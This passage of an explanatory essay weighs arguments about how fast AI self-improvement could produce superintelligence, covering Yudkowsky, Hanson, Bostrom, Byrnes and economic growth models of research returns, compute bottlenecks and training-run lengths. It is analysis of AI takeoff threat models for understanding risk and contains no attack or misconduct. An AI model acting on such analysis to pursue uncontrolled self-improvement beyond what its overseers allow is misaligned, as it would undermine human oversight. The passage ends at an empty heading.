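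Hanson found support in what Lenat did after EURISKO. Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, so he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson thought this reasonable, and argued that if knowledge matters more than design, a better design is less likely to produce a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge about the real world. He proposed replacing every English name in such a system with a random string of letters and checking what it could still do. In his view, intelligence is the ability to learn many things, and a system could have that ability before it has learned them.

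Hanson and Yudkowsky have both turned out to be partly right. Large language models get much of their ability from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that content matters. But a general learning method extracts that content from the text, without anyone entering it as a set of facts, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. A better design for a frontier model is still of no use until developers have trained a model that uses it. The argument for a takeoff within hours depends on existing computers being able to use the insight straight away, which they could do if it improved a model already trained or made training itself extremely fast.

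### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky and Soares use the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has thresholds. In 2013, Yudkowsky had already used the same history in an argument about self-improvement:

1. Natural selection is a slow and blind way to design anything, and it worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals.
2. It still improved the brains of human ancestors at a steady or rising rate. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, for instance, did not take ten times as long as going from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
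3. Better brain designs therefore did not become drastically harder to find on the way to human intelligence, and there is no known reason why they should do so just above it.
4. An AI that improves itself becomes a better designer as it goes, whereas natural selection did not.

This was one reason he expected self-improvement either to peter out or to accelerate. As further evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level, he cited research on human error and the fact that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

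The argument is useful against the view that every small gain in intelligence requires a huge increase in computing power. If that had been true of human ancestors, they would have needed brains a hundred times as large, and they didn't. It is weaker evidence of how large the gains from better AI research would be. Yudkowsky called his comparison of evolutionary intervals "incredibly oversimplified" and discussed several complications. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, so steady progress could hide diminishing returns. A design that is easy for evolution to find may be hard for engineers to find, and vice versa. The evidence is also biased, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to notice how hard it was to evolve.

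Humans can also accumulate knowledge over generations, and that ability may have been a one-time gain that an AI can't repeat. Hanson's point about content applies here. People went from the first farms to the Moon without any great change in their brains, so most of that achievement came from knowledge that many generations had gathered. Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee can't begin to gather such knowledge. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. The two positions are compatible, since better brains made the knowledge possible but collecting it still took thousands of years.

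The claim that a takeoff could happen within hours comes from premise 4, combined with the assumption that an AI could redesign itself at the speed of a computer. The evidence from evolution doesn't support that timescale, since the improvements took millions of years and their benefits took thousands more to appear.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, uses it to compare different reasons for expecting a fast takeoff:

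rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The argument is that once AI can do research, it will add greatly to optimization power, and recalcitrance will not rise as much. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance would then increase, and intelligence would grow faster.

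Dividing effort by difficulty is a sound way to organise the question, but it doesn't determine how long a takeoff would take. If the effort doubles and the difficulty halves, progress becomes four times as fast, and a month's work takes about a week. For a year's progress to fit into an hour, the ratio has to rise almost 8,800-fold. The claim of a takeoff within hours therefore depends on the size of the increase, which needs evidence from outside the formula, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up research and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

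People can also expect a fast takeoff based on opposite assumptions. According to Byrnes, those who expect language models to cause one usually think that AI is very difficult to improve and will become more so, but that research effort will grow even more. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low, so his argument doesn't depend on a large increase in effort.

### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

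Byrnes thinks that a takeoff could be sharp without recursive self-improvement. In his view, there is a fairly simple method behind general intelligence, which the human brain uses and nobody has discovered. He gives the following reasons:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit into a rather small genome. The same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets without any modification for those tasks.
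2. Large language models don't have this algorithm, and no amount of further training or engineering will take them to superintelligence.
3. Once somebody finds the algorithm and it starts to do anything impressive, superintelligence will require very little more research or computing power.

Byrnes estimates that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research remain. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics chip could train and run an AI with human ability and speed. He therefore expects the new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in 0 to 2 years.

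Byrnes expects the last part to be quick because of how such an AI would learn. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what humans already know. He compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. Developers could also give the AI more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies. Self-improvement might shorten the process somewhat, but most of it would be over by then.

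Byrnes does not predict a takeoff within hours. He expects training from scratch to adult human level to take perhaps a couple of weeks. At the fast end of his range, a single training run passes both human level and superintelligence, possibly within the same week. That would be a hard takeoff. Two years would be too long to count as one, but Byrnes starts counting well before human level, so the takeoff itself would be shorter than his full range. His shortest times depend on premise 3, specifically that training will be short and that nothing will slow it down near human level.

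An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes admits that technologies with huge profit potential rarely appear in sudden breakthroughs, but he lists simple ideas that people missed for a long time, including wheels on suitcases. He also notes that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof may still turn out to be elegant.

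Another objection, in the style of Christiano, is that speed, scale and copying could make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reached human level, so progress would be gradual. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff requires an obstacle that is slow to remove and that holds the AI back from superintelligence without stopping it from doing impressive things. He can't think of one. He would answer Hanson's objection about content by saying that an intelligent system doesn't need to know everything in advance. The superintelligence he imagines might know nothing about cryptocurrency at first, but it could become a leading expert in a day.

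Premise 1 is the strongest part of the case. The brain proves that a physical system can learn in this general way, and the size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to find and can take a long time to produce results. Human brains take decades to reach adult ability. Byrnes expects a machine to need only a couple of weeks because developers will make the algorithm efficient and run it on many processors at once, but nobody can test that until the algorithm exists.

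Several developments would count against Byrnes:

- **Language models succeed without a new algorithm.** Byrnes's test is whether an AI can plan a company, found it and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He wrote that the systems of 2025 were nowhere near this and that their successors would never manage it. If they did, premise 2 would be false.
- **Language models become independent researchers.** He expects them to remain useful research tools, much like programming software or search engines. This prediction is easier to check than the one about companies, because it can fail much sooner.
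- **A brain-like AI makes slow progress.** If such a system did impressive intellectual work and then remained well short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of research, there would have to be an obstacle of the kind Byrnes can't think of.
- **Training turns out to be expensive.** If a brain-like AI needed a large data centre and many months to reach human level, his estimates of time and computing power would both be wrong.

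No such algorithm has appeared yet, but this is weak evidence against him because he thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. The gradual improvement of language models does not refute him either. In a note from July 2026, he argues that they improved gradually because they depend on data and computing power in a way that brain-like AI would not.

### Many rounds or one jump

Some of these arguments depend on a long series of improvements, each helping to produce the next, while others depend on only one large change. The table shows the main way each argument could fail.

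| Argument | Rounds or jump | What the claim of hours depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting software | Many rounds | Short rounds with large gains | Returns diminish, or one step in the loop is slow |
| Human evolution | Many rounds | Redesign at computer speed | The gains don't carry over from evolution to engineering |
| Bostrom's ratio, with AI doing the research | Many rounds | A rise of several thousandfold in the ratio | Difficulty rises as fast as effort |
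| Fast thinking and copying | One jump in research speed, then many rounds | Research that is nearly all thinking | Experiments set the pace |
| Spare computers | One jump | Ability that grows nearly in line with computing power | More hardware helps only a little, or little is spare |
| A decisive insight | One jump | Immediate use on existing computers | No such insight exists, or training is slow |
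| Byrnes's simple core | One jump | Very short training | Learning is slow, or progress stalls near human level |

An argument that needs many rounds of improvement can fail at any of them. For ability to double ten times in a day, each doubling can take no more than 2.4 hours on average, so one slow step in every round would rule it out. Diminishing returns are also a serious problem, because a small loss in every round adds up. However, no single round has to be remarkable, since a long series of ordinary improvements is enough if the rounds are short and the gains hold up.

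Slow research does much less to weaken arguments that need only one jump. A company could spend ten years looking for an algorithm and still see a sudden change when it switched the system on. But that jump has to cover most of the distance from human level to superintelligence, because no later rounds can make up the difference. In Yudkowsky's example of the captured computers, the AI could have ten thousand times the hardware and still have five years of work left.

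The two kinds can also combine. Yudkowsky suggested that spare computers or a new insight might give an AI enough ability to start improving itself. The jump could then be smaller, but the rounds of self-improvement after it would have to be self-sustaining and fast. Evidence that returns to research diminish quickly would therefore count against this combination and the arguments that need many rounds, but it would do little to rule out a single large jump.

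## Working out whether self-improvement would sustain itself

Self-improvement can continue only if AI gets better at finding new ideas faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Most of the recent papers on intelligence explosions study this with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. The AI version keeps his equation but has software do the researchers' work.

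### The growth model

In the model, A is the efficiency of AI software. It doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to get the same result. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The speed at which efficiency improves is then:

dA/dt = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1 − β</sup>

- **λ (lambda)** is the benefit of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.
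- **β (beta)** is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and A has doubled, the same researchers improve it by only half as large a percentage each month.

With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth slows down whenever β is above zero. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how AI labour changes this. Suppose AI does all the research and a company's computing power, C, stays the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

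dA/dt = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>

The power of A on the right is the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. If p is below 1, percentage growth slows as the software improves. If p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, percentage growth speeds up and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Many papers instead use the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. As long as β is positive, r and p each exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. The two numbers usually differ, though, and r alone isn't enough to tell how sharply growth accelerates. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2 but p is only 1.25, so the doubling times shrink more slowly.

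Ord uses r for the exponent, which is p here, while Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio. Confusing the two is an easy mistake to miss because the average values in their calculation, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, happen to make both numbers about 1.39.

When p is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, so efficiency in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects this, since some limit would stop the process first. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. If dA/dt = A × log A, for example, the doublings keep getting shorter, but the total time they take has no upper limit. Economists chose a power of A because it is convenient, so the date is partly a result of that choice.

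### A worked example

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes 182 days. The table illustrates how the equation then behaves for several values of r, and is not meant as a forecast.

| r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | When doublings become shorter than a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long | 12.3 years | Never |
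| 1 | 1 | The same | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years | After about 45 doublings and 4.5 years |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 0.72 times as long | 1.7 years | After 16 doublings and 21 months |

At r = 1.9, software efficiency doubles 16 times, to about 65,000 times its starting level, before a doubling takes less than a day. The last six of those doublings take only three weeks altogether. Growth also accelerates at r = 1.2, but efficiency would have to double 45 times, a rise of about 35 trillion-fold, before a doubling took less than a day. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach computational and physical limits. Nobody knows where those limits are, but AI is much more likely to reach them within 45 doublings than within 16.

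No value of r can produce a hard takeoff from human level in this example, because the first doubling alone takes half a year. A sudden increase in labour could make that doubling much shorter. If a company replaced thousands of human researchers with millions of equally good AI researchers, it would have about a thousand times as much labour. The first doubling would then take 4.4 hours instead of 182 days if λ were 1, or almost six days if λ were 0.5.

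The equation is least reliable here. Ho and Whitfill (2025) object in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that it puts no limit on how much research people or AIs can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it would give infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones built the model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Nobody has tested it on a research workforce that grows a thousandfold.

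The example is also about efficiency, and a 65,000-fold gain gives a company 65,000 times as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its intelligence. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. They think including intelligence could raise r, because smarter researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, or lower it, because intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

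### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Ho and Whitfill did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and progress by earlier estimates of how quickly each field had reduced the computing power it needed. From these figures, they worked out the most probable values of λ and β.

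Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that r has a 90% probability of being in that range if the model and data are sound. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so acceleration is more likely than not but far from certain.

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate that, without other obstacles, progress would be ten times as fast as today about 17 months after full automation. They averaged the exponents across the three fields, and with those averages each doubling of efficiency makes growth 31% faster.

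Their average λ of 1.40 is a weak point because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should keep the speedup below twofold. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, progress still accelerates, but less sharply, and takes about 23 months to reach the tenfold pace instead of 17.

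Problems with the data could make estimates of r too low or too high. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which draw heavily on work in computer vision. If research effort has grown more slowly across all the relevant fields than in the ones Ho and Whitfill counted, the true r is higher than estimated. On the other hand, computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some software improvements are valuable only in very large models. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates may credit software with gains that depended on more chips, which would make r too high.

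Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't count papers. From late 2022, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency grew about threefold. Computing power makes up around two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight when estimating research effort. On these figures, research effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96, close enough to 1 that a small error in any input could change the conclusion.

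### Computing power for experiments

A software-only takeoff would have to rely on roughly the chips companies already have. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power. Software improvements would have to make up for that lost half before progress could accelerate.

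Additional AI researchers would also have to share the same computing power for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour contributes a third of research effort and computing power two-thirds, doubling the labour alone raises research effort by only 26%. Under this assumption, self-improvement would accelerate only if r/3 were above 1. Dividing their central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, by 3 gives 0.4 to 0.63, so self-improvement would slow down in all three fields.

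That calculation assumes a particular answer to how well extra thinking can replace missing experiments. A good researcher can often plan an experiment more carefully or learn the same thing from a smaller one, but an untested idea may still turn out to be wrong. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive a different test for each case:

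- **σ above 1:** Labour can replace experiments well enough that progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** Progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share is above 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation.
- **σ below 1:** Fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

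A ceiling can still allow a lot of acceleration. In Davidson's 2025 research note *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one version of the formula has a σ of 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast as it is today. A doubling that used to take 182 days would take six, and later doublings would take longer as ideas got harder to find. This could compress years of progress into months, which is enough for an intelligence explosion, but it could not produce doublings within hours.

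Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. This method gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power.

Their other version of the model counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of total computing power. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, even though each unit of computing power costs less. This version gives an estimated σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments. Data from the same companies therefore support both answers, depending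 on which kind of experiment matters.

Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used to train finished models. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, so the data are a poor basis for judging how companies adjust it. They acknowledge that the assumption could make their result for large experiments badly wrong.

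In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue that better algorithms could loosen this constraint. Algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run more and more of them. They conclude that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on fixed hardware. This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but much less well if they need experiments close to the size of the best current model. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed for an experiment and for the full training run by the same proportion, but companies can use the freed compute to train a more capable model, and the next experiments then have to be close to that model's size.

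AI could get around the constraint by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu note that if researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. This advantage could change the conditions for an intelligence explosion if it keeps growing, but not if it stays fixed.

There is also evidence that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in which algorithmic progress in pre-training was about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until a company had more chips to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues offer a less pessimistic explanation, which is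 that developers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected to have more chips every year. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms and find them.

### Data

AI developers have so far relied heavily on text from the internet and on examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. People may also be unable to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

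Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where models' attempts can be checked and the models can learn from the results. AI research has a similar advantage, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result is better. Biology often requires slow and expensive physical experiments. An AI could therefore keep improving at AI research while its knowledge of biology grew much more slowly.

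Data could still limit self-improvement if most apparent gains in software really come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks this is the case. They suggest that filtering out poor training text is a one-time gain, but that developers could keep producing new practice problems for post-training. AI might also be able to design those problems. Ho and Whitfill think that if better data explains most past progress, that is a reason to consider an explosion less likely, though they add that AI could check, filter and create data too. They propose controlled experiments to separate gains in data from gains in algorithms, because published papers usually mix the two.

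### Tasks that resist automation

The growth model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Suppose people still had to do 10% of it, and every project needed all the parts in fixed proportions. Output could then rise at most tenfold, even if all the human researchers moved to that 10% and any number of AI researchers did the rest. If AI learned to do half of the remaining human tasks, the maximum would rise to twentyfold.

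The maximum can therefore keep rising if AI keeps taking over tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that better technology both increases the research AI can do with each unit of computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example with fixed proportions, if the human share halves whenever software efficiency doubles, the maximum doubles too, and the feedback is as strong as it would be under full automation. If the share falls more slowly, the feedback is weaker. The model leaves out limits on experiments, so a shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion even where the model allows one.

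Davidson and three economists studied the same obstacle in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), but included research on hardware as well as software. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, sufficiently fast automation in both fields could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. The result doesn't show that automation will be fast enough, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow research down.

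Cunningham and colleagues describe how partial automation could cause a "growth spurt" that ends by itself. Suppose training has two steps, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Total efficiency can then at most double, however much the AI improves that step. Growth is also limited when a step has little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, optimizing it can at most double its speed. During a spurt, progress might look self-sustaining until the parts that AI can improve are close to their limits.

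Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. An AI might improve faster and faster at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. This acceleration would sustain itself, but it would not be a takeoff to far beyond human level in everything people do. It could become one if the AI discovered, say, a much better way of learning from few examples.

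### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that people who predict one have not justified their assumptions about growth. He points out that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks can hold back a process even when most of it speeds up, and that computers have physical limits. He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have often led to only roughly linear gains in what computers can do.

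The growth model already includes Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. β measures how quickly this happens, and progress still accelerates if λ is larger than β. Research in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware has needed more and more people to sustain the same rate of progress, but those fields couldn't produce their own researchers, whereas AI might. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion, because it depends on how strong they are.

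Thorstad is more persuasive about the burden of proof. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and rest on data that the researchers who made them call flawed, so they are not strong evidence for sustained acceleration. His point about linear gains also weakens any argument that treats efficiency as intelligence. If each doubling of efficiency added only a small, fixed amount of ability, an efficiency explosion would produce a much less dramatic rise in what AI could do.

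### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so the test for full automation can't show how strong the feedback is today. Cunningham and colleagues derive a test that applies at any stage. They ask whether AI progress would speed up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it requires the product of three numbers to be above 1:

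1. The returns to research effort, r.
2. The percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.
3. The percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its software becomes 1% more efficient.

If AI did all the research and only labour mattered, the last two numbers would multiply to 1 in the standard model, and the test would again be whether r is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, research effort would have to double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. They therefore put the threshold at about 15% more research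 effort per point.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Studies from around the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. At 9%, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, so growth would slow without more people or chips.

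The true figure for this period is probably even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Research also needs computing power, so making engineers more productive raises total research effort by a smaller percentage. But 9% is an average, and recent models may have added much more per point than earlier ones. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their margin of error is also large, because they have almost no direct evidence for the second of the three numbers.

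An experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggests one reason why the feedback is still weak. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for speed competitions. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at a labour cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The experiment covered only one small task, and METR based the agents' cost curve on a single run. But if better models also use up the easy ideas and then get stuck, adding more copies of them will do little to sustain progress.

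A stronger feedback loop might form through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total feedback above the threshold even if software alone fell short, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. A company has to raise money, then buy and install the chips, so acceleration that depended on this loop would be self-sustaining but far too slow for a hard takeoff.

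## Working out how long each round of improvement takes

In practice, AI improves in rounds. Researchers find some improvements, build them into a model and test it, and only then have a better AI to look for the next improvements. The growth model instead treats improvement as continuous, as if every better algorithm immediately made all the AI researchers better. Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works out how the length of a round, or generation time, changes the mathematics. The claim of a takeoff within hours depends more directly on generation time than on anything else.

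### Why large gains are not enough

Ord uses the example of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The howl grows in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before the loudspeaker can amplify it again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second, so the growth seems smooth. Such short steps hardly matter, but a round of AI research can last months or years.

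Ord therefore replaces the continuous equation with one that counts rounds:

A<sub>n+1</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> + f(A<sub>n</sub>)

A<sub>n</sub> is the AI's capability after n rounds, and f(A<sub>n</sub>) is the gain from the next round. If every round takes the same time, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount.

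Suppose capability starts at 2, each round adds the square of the current level, and a round takes three months. Capability then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over a year. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after six weeks, halfway through the first round.

A hard takeoff doesn't need infinite capability, so this result can't rule one out, but it shows that a continuous equation can predict an explosion before anything has had time to improve. Doubling time can mislead in the same way, because it combines the length of a round with the gain. If a three-month round makes an AI a thousand times as capable, the doubling time is nine days, but the developers still have to wait three months for the improved AI.

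### When the rounds get shorter

Growth towards infinity is possible if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of the nth round T<sub>n</sub> and its gain ΔA<sub>n</sub>, and proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite time if and only if:

ΣT<sub>n</sub> converges, and ΣΔA<sub>n</sub> diverges to +∞

In words, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any limit. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the condition on time, since they total two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, however large the gains, because their total length grows without limit even though each round is shorter than the one before. If the rounds shorten fast enough, adding the same small amount in each one is enough to meet the condition on gains.

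The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. In his example, AI takes over the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI work twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Ord points out that making computers faster has required more and more researchers and money, and that physical limits would end the process.

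The first doubling takes up half of Solomonoff's four years, and the first ten take up all but the last day and a half. A takeoff of several rounds therefore can't be shorter than its first round, however quickly the later ones shrink. A takeoff can happen within hours only if the rounds are already very short when AI reaches human level.

### How long the rounds are now

Researchers can improve AI in several ways, and the time per round differs enormously between them.

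| What changes in a round | Length of one round | Ten rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The process for making chips | Up to decades | Up to centuries |
| The supply of chips and data centres | Usually years | Decades |
| The model, through new pre-training | Three months or more | At least two and a half years |
| The model, through more post-training | Varies, and developers rarely publish it | Unknown |
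| The software around the model | As little as seconds | As little as minutes |

Ord's example of a round that takes decades is the search for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the circuits of the most advanced chips. Hardware rounds may also be getting longer, whereas the rounds in Solomonoff's example get shorter. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would then arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

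The software around a model includes its instructions, its tools and the program that decides when to call the model. An AI can rewrite some of this software in seconds. Ord expects the gains to run out quickly, because this software is only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that kept redesigning its own tools would probably make some progress and then stop improving, because the model using them would not have changed.

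Post-training is more promising because it changes the model itself. Chan and colleagues list it, along with more efficient training, as a possible way around long training runs, but say it is unclear how much either can achieve. They know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back an intelligence explosion.

### Whether training runs could become much shorter

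Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, looked at 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It expected the growth to stop around 2027, when training runs would last about nine months.

The reason for this limit is that a developer who waits can use better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would lose to one that started later. Epoch AI's newer estimate is lower because it uses more recent trends, in which algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much computing power for the same money. If a run can use only what is available when it starts, its best length in years is:

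1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71, or about 8.6 months

By the same formula, if AI sped up research so that algorithmic efficiency grew ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about a month. For the best length to be an hour, algorithms would have to improve almost threefold every hour. Progress would therefore have to speed up before it gave developers a reason to shorten their training runs.

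Shortening a training run also uses up efficiency gains that could have made the model more capable. In an hour, a given set of chips can do only 1/2,160 of the calculations it does in 90 days. To produce an equally good model in that hour, training would have to become 2,160 times as efficient, which takes about 11 doublings. If efficiency triples each year, that is seven years of progress.

Davidson studied this trade-off in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimates very roughly that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining it has to double six times, because developers use one of the doublings to halve the training time. On this estimate, retraining delays the acceleration by only about 20%.

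The delay is much larger if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Davidson also made a simple spreadsheet model that starts with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025. If better algorithms take effect immediately, capability in the model reaches infinity in 1.3 to 8 months, depending on how sharply progress accelerates. If the AI also has to be retrained, capability takes 4.6 to 27 months to reach infinity when the first training run takes 100 days, and 3.2 to 16 months when it takes 30 days.

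None of the cases with retraining is a hard takeoff, even though the assumptions at the fast end are extreme. The model may overstate the speed of progress, because it assumes the AI is retrained continuously, with no minimum length for a round. But Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the model leaves out post-training and improvements that let a finished AI run on less compute. Davidson thinks these could allow a very fast takeoff without any new pre-training.

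### What hour-long rounds would require

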